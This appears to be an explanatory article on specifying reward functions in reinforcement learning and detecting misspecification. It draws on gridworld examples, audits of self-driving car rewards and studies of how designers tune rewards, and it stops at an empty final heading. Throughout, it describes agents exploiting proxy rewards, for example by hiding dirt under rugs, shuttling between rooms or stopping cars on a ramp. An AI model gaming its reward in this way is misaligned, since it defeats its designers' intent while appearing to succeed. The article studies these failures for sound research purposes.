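# Specifying reward functions in reinforcement learning and comparing them to detect misspecification

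## Reward functions and what it means to misspecify one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that handle objects and, more recently, language models. In each case, someone has to supply the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent might do. This rule is the learning algorithm's only description of the task. If it rewards something the designer did not want, a capable agent will learn to do that thing well.

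### The basic terms

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as a position on a board. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The triple (s, a, s') is a transition, and the reward function assigns it a number, R(s, a, s'). Training adjusts the agent's policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

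One run through the environment is a trajectory: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted down:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, it keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and makes an early reward worth more than a late one. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

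Either the policy or the environment can be random, so a policy's score is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], averaged over the trajectories it produces. An optimal policy, π* = argmax J(π), has the highest score. Regret is the return lost by following some other policy, J(π*) − J(π). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a more general form, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), which is the loss, measured by reward function R₁, of using policy π₂ instead of π₁. This form suits an agent trained on the wrong reward, where R₁ is the right reward, π₁ is the policy the agent should have learned, and π₂ is the policy it did learn.

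### True reward, proxy reward and ranking

The true reward is the reward function that captures what the designer wants. Researchers can define one for a benchmark. Outside benchmarks, usually nobody has written it down, and the agent trains instead on a proxy reward, such as a hand-written formula, a sensor reading, or a model fitted to people's judgements.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small world in which the proxy reward and the true reward differ by design. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The proxy counts the cells that a sensor does not read as dirty, including dirty cells covered by a rug. Osei trained a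 neural network on the proxy alone. Its final policy laid two rugs and delivered no dirt, scoring 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Across 20 random layouts, a scripted policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy, and one that laid rugs averaged 24.0. The proxy therefore barely distinguishes removing dirt from covering it, and covering it takes fewer steps.

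Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. Their definition is about a language model's answers, but the idea also applies to policies. Any reward function gives every policy an expected return and so ranks all policies from worst to best. A proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks policies differently from the true reward.

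The definition depends only on how a reward function ranks policies, not on the reward values themselves. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the returns but not the ranking. Potential-based shaping, a particular way of adding rewards for progress, also leaves the ranking unchanged. Conversely, two reward functions can be almost equal everywhere and still rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function multiplied by an arbitrarily small positive number and the same function multiplied by the negative of that number.

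### Two rooms

In a toy example, an agent is in room 0 or room 1 and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward R is 1 whenever the next room is room 1, so the designer wants the agent to go there and stay. The faulty reward is 1 only for the move from room 0 to room 1. A designer who wants the agent in room 1 could easily make this mistake by rewarding only its arrival.

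| Policy, starting in room 0 | Return under R | Return under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 and stay | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1 |
| Shuttle back and forth | 1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 + … = 1.33 | 1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 + … = 1.33 |
| Never leave room 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both reward functions rank never leaving last, but they reverse the order of the top two policies. Under the faulty reward, the agent can earn the arrival reward again by going out and coming back in, so an agent that learns perfectly will keep doing this. Its regret under R is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, a third of the best possible return.

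Policies that randomize their actions fall in between. If the agent always leaves room 0 and stays in room 1 with probability p, its expected return is 4/(3 − p) under R and (4 − 2p)/(3 − p) under the faulty reward. As p rises from 0 to 1, the return under R rises from 1.33 to 2, while the faulty return falls from 1.33 to 1. Among these policies, training that raises the faulty return in small steps therefore lowers the return under R at every step, well before the agent reaches pure shuttling.

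### How common a wrong ranking is

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Such reversals are nearly unavoidable. Hackability is narrower than misspecification, because a proxy can also go wrong by ranking two policies equally when the true reward ranks one above the other.

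The paper's example is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen treats some outcomes as equal that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included.

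Even this limited safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can clean rooms with some probability, a proxy that omits the kitchen can score a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen always earns 0.4 from the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies the same.

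The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a), where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these counts, then each reward function defines a direction in which expected return increases. Whenever two such directions differ, some small step raises expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. If policies can be random, there is always a policy from which such a step leads to another policy.

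Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore misspecified in the strict sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether the trained policy is good, bad or disastrous. Regret measures the size of the harm. If the faulty reward in the two rooms had paid 0.9 for staying in room 1 as well as 1 for arriving, staying would have returned 1.9 and shuttling still 1.33, so an agent that learned this imperfect reward properly would stay in room 1 and lose nothing.

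### A wrong reward or a failed learner

Bad behaviour after training does not prove that the reward was bad, because the learning may have failed. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching undergraduates, has an example small enough to settle the question by calculation. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. The goal, in the opposite corner, is eight steps away and has a reward of 10. Two pits, each four steps away, have a reward of −10 and end the episode. Every other step has a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95. Students can edit these numbers, and one exercise is to make the pit reward positive.

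The shortest walk to the goal has a return of 6.38, which is 10 × 0.95⁷ minus the discounted penalty for seven steps. A walk into a pit with reward x has a return of 0.857x − 0.285, which is x × 0.95³ minus the discounted penalty for three steps. The two returns are equal at x = 7.774, so walking to the goal is optimal only when x is below that value, and walking into the pit becomes optimal once x exceeds it.

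With the pit's reward set to +20, falling in gives a return of 16.86. Q-learning, which builds a table of estimated returns from experience, learned to fall into the pit in all ten of Jueng's runs. The algorithm worked correctly and found the best policy for the reward as written.

With the pit at +5, falling in returns only about 4.0, so reaching the goal is still optimal. The agent again ended up in a pit on all ten runs. A pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so episodes rarely lasted long enough for the agent to discover the goal's reward. Jueng classes this as a failure of exploration, not of the reward, but admits to having first thought the opposite. The two failures look the same in the agent's behavior, so distinguishing them requires computing the optimal policy separately, which is easy with 25 cells but usually infeasible in a task of practical size.

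The diagnosis is right about the optimal policy, but the +5 reward for pits also contributed to the failure. Under the original reward of −10, walking into a pit returns about −8.9, which is worse than the −2 from wandering forever. At +5, walking into a pit returns 4.0, which is much better than wandering. The change kept the same optimal policy but reversed the order of some of the worse ones, and the learner got stuck among those. With the pits at −10, the same algorithm reached the goal at every exploration rate Jueng tried. This is a good argument for defining misspecification over the whole ranking of policies and not just the top, because training often stops short of the optimum, and the order of the suboptimal policies then determines what the agent does.

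Practitioners seem to make the opposite mistake to Jueng's first reading and blame the algorithm too readily. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, lists six usual causes of a run that "doesn't work". The list does not include the optimiser, but it does include the reward, which people suspect least. The sign of a faulty reward is that the training reward rises while the measure of the actual task falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, rates this the most dangerous kind of failure because the training log shows a success. Detecting it requires a measure of the task other than the reward.

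### Judging a reward by training on it

The usual way to evaluate a reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of the trained policy. The method takes a lot of computation because each evaluation requires at least one training run. It can also pass a bad reward function or reject a good one.

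A good reward function looks bad when training fails, which can happen by chance alone. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67 on an 8 × 8 task for agents that had the same environment, network and update rule and differed only in random seed. Someone who had trained a single agent could have judged the reward good or bad depending on the seed.

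A sensible reward can also fail to give the algorithm anything to learn from. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation and rewarded it for deciding correctly. On a metric that weights speaking and silence equally, the model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 after. Their algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. Where the model was confidently wrong, every attempt made the same mistake and earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no difference in reward to learn from. A second reward, which added a bonus for decisions that depended on the model's own reasoning, reached 0.549. Mendi and Bent do not call this an improvement because the gap is no larger than the differences they found between seeds.

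A bad reward function can look good when its flaw doesn't affect what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues give a simple example. Someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward function that ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is available, the agent goes to A and every rollout looks perfect. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the person's least preferred option. The same thing can happen in the two-room example. If the door locks behind the agent when it enters room 1, the agent can't shuttle between the rooms, and both reward functions lead to the same behaviour until somebody unlocks the door.

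Changing the environment's dynamics can expose such a flaw, just as removing an option can. Gleave and colleagues also compare two reward functions on a small grid, Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy as long as every move goes where the agent intends. If the floor is slippery, their optimal policies differ. The best policy under Cliff then takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of slipping into a square with a penalty of 4.

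The flaw can appear even when the environment stays the same. In a maze task, the same researchers tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. The policies trained this way had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the learned reward functions scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reliable only on the transitions the first policies took, which differ from those an untrained policy takes.

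Sometimes rollouts contain evidence of a misspecified reward that the overall success rate leaves out. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a model that scores camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points during training, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical arm, the image-based reward increased wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials, even as success rose.

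A rollout provides evidence only about the transitions the policy visits. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy, over a set of transitions the evaluator chooses.

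## Reward functions written for self-driving cars

Checking a reward function by measuring its distance from another requires a trusted one to compare it with, and most real tasks have none. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed ways to check a reward function on its own, before any training. In the most informative check, they imagined a few simple car journeys, calculated the return each reward function would give them, and judged whether those returns ranked the journeys sensibly. They sampled 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from venues that focus on driving. They studied ten closely, and for nine of those they had to ask the authors for missing details.

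### Why driving is hard to specify

A self-driving car should reach its destination quickly, obey the law and avoid collisions. It should also save fuel, limit wear, keep its passengers comfortable and do little harm to people outside. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a designer must express each of these goals as a number and combine the numbers into one, usually as a weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists at least 16 weights, including 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and 0.03 for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

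Even a single attribute can be hard to define. Progress, for example, could be rewarded at each step by the share of the route covered, so that a full trip earns a total of 1. Knox and colleagues compare two taxi services under this rule. One always drops its passengers halfway, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5 per trip, but the researchers would certainly choose the second for their own commutes. Obeying the law is even harder to define, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit and differ between regions.

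Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, residents and others with a stake in how a car drives also want different things. The weight each group deserves may depend on the place and the company running the car. An ideal design might therefore need many reward functions, or one that takes this context as an input.

There is also no accepted way to tell whether a designer has succeeded. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. They report that designers mostly rely on the rollout method, despite its weaknesses.

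The last difficulty is delayed feedback. Much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered, so it is hard for a learning algorithm to identify which actions contributed to the outcome. This tempts designers to add rewards for whatever usually accompanies good driving.

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding the weighting problem by pricing everything in money. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car on such a reward.

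### Eight checks

| Check | What to look for | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, added to rewards for outcomes without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward function rank differently | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a halfway crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 tolerated at least as many crashes as a drunk 16–17-year-old has |
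| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 author groups who described their process |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

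The final journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), treats failure on the first five checks as a fault and failure on the last three as a warning. The finding on missing attributes is the least firm of the eight because it depends on the auditors' own list of what matters in driving, and on judgements such as whether a penalty for acceleration also covers fuel use and comfort.

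The finding on shaping also involves judgement, since few papers discuss shaping openly. The auditors were confident that 13 publications used it and thought two more were arguable. Typical terms rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 belonged to the closely studied group, and none of those eight separated its shaping terms from its true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only one discussed the harm from shaping, which was that its racing cars missed the best path because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

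That case is also the mild loophole in the table. To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues take a trajectory with the bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove the behaviour, and compare the returns of the two trajectories. Comparing shuttling with staying in the two-room example is one such test.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) later found a clearer loophole in Roach, a popular driving reward. Roach rewards the car at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Because traffic lights in their simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward for standing still when it turned red again. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but even the finished policies slowed down as they approached a green light.

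### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would rather have the parked car. Nine of the ten closely studied reward functions allowed the comparison. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible. These are the returns for six of the nine:

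| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a hard-coded target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two put the crash at the bottom. (For the crowd task the paper prints a crash return of −516, but its stated formula gives −2,342, and the crash rate it goes on to report follows from that larger figure.)

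The CARLA reward is one example of a wrong ordering. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so one metre of progress offsets 50,000 wrecks. The racing reward gives credit for speed along the track and has no collision term, which is reasonable in a video game, and the auditors say that nobody should hold it to real-world safety standards. Without the racing reward, six of the eight remaining rewards get the order wrong.

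The returns depend on assumptions. The auditors assumed otherwise faultless driving, and used a route length of 1 km where a paper gave too little information about it. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would tend to reduce the effect of a crash on the return, because the crash comes after the progress. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 30 seconds away shrinks to about 5 per cent of its size. In most of the failing cases, the returns for crashing and parking differ by hundreds of points, so modest changes in the assumptions would not reverse their order.

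### How much risk a reward allows

Putting a certain crash below parking is a low bar. A real car faces a small chance of crashing on every trip, so the third check asks how large that chance can be before staying parked gives the better return. The break-even point is the probability of success p that solves

G(park) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Suppose a reward function gives 100 for progress over a 10 km trip, spread evenly along the route, and −100 for a collision. Parking returns 0, a completed trip returns 100, and a crash halfway returns 50 − 100 = −50. If a car completes the trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return equals that of parking when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 1/3, or one success for every two crashes. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often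 has a higher expected return than staying parked.

In this example, the car receives a reward of 10 per kilometre of progress. Driving has a net reward of zero when the reward for progress between crashes equals the penalty for one crash. For this to happen at one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty must be 10 × 500,000, or 5 million. That is 50,000 times the reward for completing the trip.

Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the two reward functions that had passed the previous check. For the intersection, p is 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash per 0.11 km. For the crowd, p is 0.962, or about 25 successes for each crash. The path is 40 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash per 1.02 km. One crash in every 26 trips would be unacceptable at any length, although the short paths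 make the distances look especially bad.

For comparison, they took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. The crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, still allows 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk driver of that age would have. Such a driver would crash roughly once every 2,000 km, and setting the break-even point at that rate in the 10 km example would take a penalty of 20,000. The seven reward functions that failed the previous check have no break-even rate, since they favour setting off even when a halfway crash is certain.

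A designer might answer that a realistic penalty would teach the car never to move. A car that is still learning and crashes every 10 km would lose 5 million in reward for every 100 it earned. It would correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, so it would stay parked and gain no experience from which to improve. On this view, published rewards use low penalties so that the agent can practise.

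Knox and colleagues reply that designers can get the practice in other ways, by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or by adding shaping openly and rigorously. They add that no single lenient penalty works, because the right amount depends on how well the agent currently drives. In the 10 km example, a penalty below 100 keeps the beginner driving, but once the car manages 1,000 km between crashes, the penalty can rise to nearly 10,000 before parking becomes the better choice. The true reward should not change whenever the agent improves, so they propose fixing the true penalty at the realistic level and treating any reduction as temporary shaping that shrinks to zero during training. The reply is sound in principle, but they did not test it, and they leave learning from a reward that passes the checks to future research.

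### Tuning, and what happens when the agent improves

All eight author groups who described their design process started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the trained agent drove well enough. The auditors suspected that designers then train the final agent for longer than any of the agents they used for tuning. If so, designers choose the reward by watching a weaker agent than the final one.

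Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's capability affects its behaviour under a misspecified reward. In one simulation, cars on a ramp merge onto a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a trained policy controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, while the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

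An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns more reward. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the ten slow to 26 metres per second and it drives at 20, for an average of 25.5. If it stays on the ramp, the ten continue at 30 and its speed is 0, for an average of 27.3. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only a limited amount, even though it never finishes its commute.

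The researchers built nine such proxies across four simulations covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They describe three ways a proxy can go wrong. It can give the right goals the wrong weights, measure a goal by the wrong quantity, as in the highway case, or measure it over too small an area or time. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and for some tasks by training longer or allowing finer control. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. In four of those, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size and was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller agents.

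Greater capability can improve the true reward as well as the proxy. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks survived longer, passed more checkpoints and did better on both rewards. One of the five harmful cases also depends on whose interests define the true reward. The insulin proxy minimises a medical measure of risk, and larger networks did reduce that risk. The result counts as a failure only because the researchers based the true reward on a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, and the safer treatment's extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have.

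Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the true reward fell, so a positive correlation is weak protection against reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this by training a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one. The set includes only proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so it would probably exclude the highway speed proxy, the only one with a negative correlation.

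### Driving rewards since the audit

The ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely date from 2017 to 2020, and some later designers have responded to them directly. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) starts with a car whose route is blocked by an obstacle. A human would wait, but a car that loses reward every second may get more reward by crashing. The intersection reward in Knox and colleagues' audit has this flaw. It subtracts 0.05 for each second of waiting and 10 for a collision, so the penalty for waiting 200 seconds equals the penalty for a crash. Episodes end after 20 or 60 seconds, too soon for the flaw to appear.

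Their own reward has no penalty for running out of time, though it still penalises driving below a desired speed. It also adds a risk term, which lowers the reward as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles, before any collision. In simulated intersections, the risk term cut collisions by an average of 21 percentage points across three levels of traffic. Collisions fell from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of trips in the lightest traffic and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent in the heaviest. Some of these collisions were replaced by cars leaving the road, which rose from almost none to 7.3 per cent of trips in the lightest traffic and 12.8 per cent in the heaviest. In the heaviest traffic, the combined rate of both failures fell from 62.7 to 51.6 per cent.

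Jaeger and colleagues instead removed most of the terms. Their reward gives up to 100 for completing the route and reduces that amount for minor violations such as speeding, while a collision ends the episode. This design follows Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes rather than methods. On a set of CARLA routes, the resulting policy had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for the Roach method, and far fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

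Yet this reward fails the parking check. A collision ends the trip and subtracts only 1 point, so a halfway crash returns 49 and a parked car 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that early in training the agent would not lose reward for starting to drive, an objection that Knox and colleagues had tried to answer. The main deterrent is the progress that a crash forfeits. A crash loses 51 points halfway along the route, but only 6 with 5 per cent left. Ranking the halfway crash above parking does little damage as long as the car can finish safely, because a clean trip still has the highest return. It matters when a trip is too dangerous to attempt, because the best policy under this reward is still to set off.

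Several recent systems train on a benchmark's own measure of driving quality, the PDM score. *NoRD* (2026) gives the formula, in which every quantity lies between 0 and 1:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, an at-fault crash scores 0. A parked car with full marks for everything except progress scores 7/12, and a perfect drive scores 1. These scores rank the three outcomes correctly, but the break-even probability of success is 7/12, so driving scores higher on average than parking if the car crashes on fewer than five trips in 12. Each trip is a single short planned trajectory, which makes the tolerance for crashes even greater. *STEER* (2026) gives this score 80 or 90 per cent of the weight in its reward. The remaining terms reward the answer's form and consistency,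 and if they are equal for all three outcomes, the break-even point doesn't change.

Designers have also changed which attributes count. *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) drops progress and comfort from the PDM score and averages the three remaining safety terms. A parked car can then score as well as a perfect drive, so something other than this reward has to give the car an incentive to move. *DriveReward* (2026) instead supplements the score with a trained model's ratings of how well the car follows commands and obeys the law. Shaping terms also remain in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would collect indefinitely. *Beyond Self-Play and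 Scale* (2026) trains identical networks on a short reward and a long one, which lets readers see what the extra terms do.

Three of the researchers who worked on the risk term had earlier looked for better ways to validate driving rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports finding no general framework except the eight checks, and calls for an automatic one because the checks are hard to apply by hand. Loopholes are indeed hard to find by hand, since they can occur anywhere in a complicated task. Comparing crashing with parking is easier, because it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

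Researchers also still use trial and error. Abouelazm and colleagues experimented to set the weight on crashes and other events that end an episode. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates much of this process for a racing game. Peter Stone, one of the auditors, is a co-author. A language model writes candidate rewards from a text instruction, and a second model that can interpret images compares the behaviour they produce, with some human feedback. The trained agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program.

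## How practitioners tune rewards, and a check against human rankings

Trial and error is common in reward design, not just for driving. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report the survey in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, then examine the effects of this practice using a task small enough that they could compute the right answer.

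### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves through a small grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to the water.

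A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might raise the second number above the first to encourage drinking, since the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. In an earlier study of a similar task, the best list was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5].

### Rewards that suit one learner

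Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative with the algorithm and settings its designer used, but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the functions again and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Other changes to the discount factor or the learning rate produced correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

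For example, in 1,000 further runs at each value of γ, agents trained on the list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged 47 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.8 and 6 at γ = 0.99.

Changing the algorithm mattered about as much. This test used 107 lists written by human designers, all of which specify the task correctly in its easier layouts. Across Q-learning and three algorithms that train neural networks, five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

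These correlations probably overstate the problem. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some lists may drop in the ranking because they now describe a different task. Averages over ten runs are also noisy, and noise alone pushes a rank correlation towards zero. The researchers singled out one list for its large gap between algorithms: it gave 46 steps without hunger per episode with one and almost none with another. When they repeated the test with 30 runs each, the averages were 28 and 3, which is still a large gap. Such gaps matter for research because if a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then uses that reward to compare algorithms, the comparison favours its own.

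### Thirty designers

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people from four US research universities, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. Food and water could appear in different corners each time, so the reward had to work for every layout. The designers tried four reward functions on average. Some form of shaping was added by 97 per cent of the designers, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward.

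Sixteen of the 30 designers (53 per cent) submitted a reward that misspecified the task. For each layout, the researchers computed the optimal policy under the submitted reward and discount factor, and checked whether it avoided hunger for as long as the optimal policy under the true reward. Because this test does not rely on trained agents, a failure is a fault in the specification rather than the learning. Twenty-five designers passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

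One reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], failed only at the longer distance. It gives 0.5 per step for standing at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for eating. A rough calculation that ignores discounting shows why distance matters. An agent that reaches the food before it gets thirsty eats about ten times, which earns it at most 5 more than staying at the water. It then loses 0.55 for each thirsty step back. If the food is three steps away, the agent loses 1.65 on the way back, and 73 per cent of trips reach the food in time. At nine steps, it loses 4.95 and only 39 per cent of trips reach the food in time, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

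The designers' spoken comments as they worked suggest how this happens. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a matching number, without adding up what an agent could collect over time. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One designer reasoned that having neither need is best, being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and having both needs is worst. That designer chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which the optimal policy is to drink indefinitely. The faulty reward in the two-room example contains the same mistake.

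The study also reports a weaker finding, that 68 per cent of designers overfitted. This is 15 of the 22 designers who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. The researchers retested each designer's rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a case as overfitting if, with any of the three, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per episode. They didn't check that the submitted reward was the better one with the designer's own algorithm, so the count includes people who simply picked the worse of their own ideas. Some differences were large, though. One designer discarded a reward that gave 28 steps without hunger per episode and submitted one that gave 0.2.

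Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn. This resembles the driving audit's advice to keep the true penalty separate from temporary shaping. Both assume that the designer can write the true reward. If nobody can, people may still be able to say which of two runs they prefer.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

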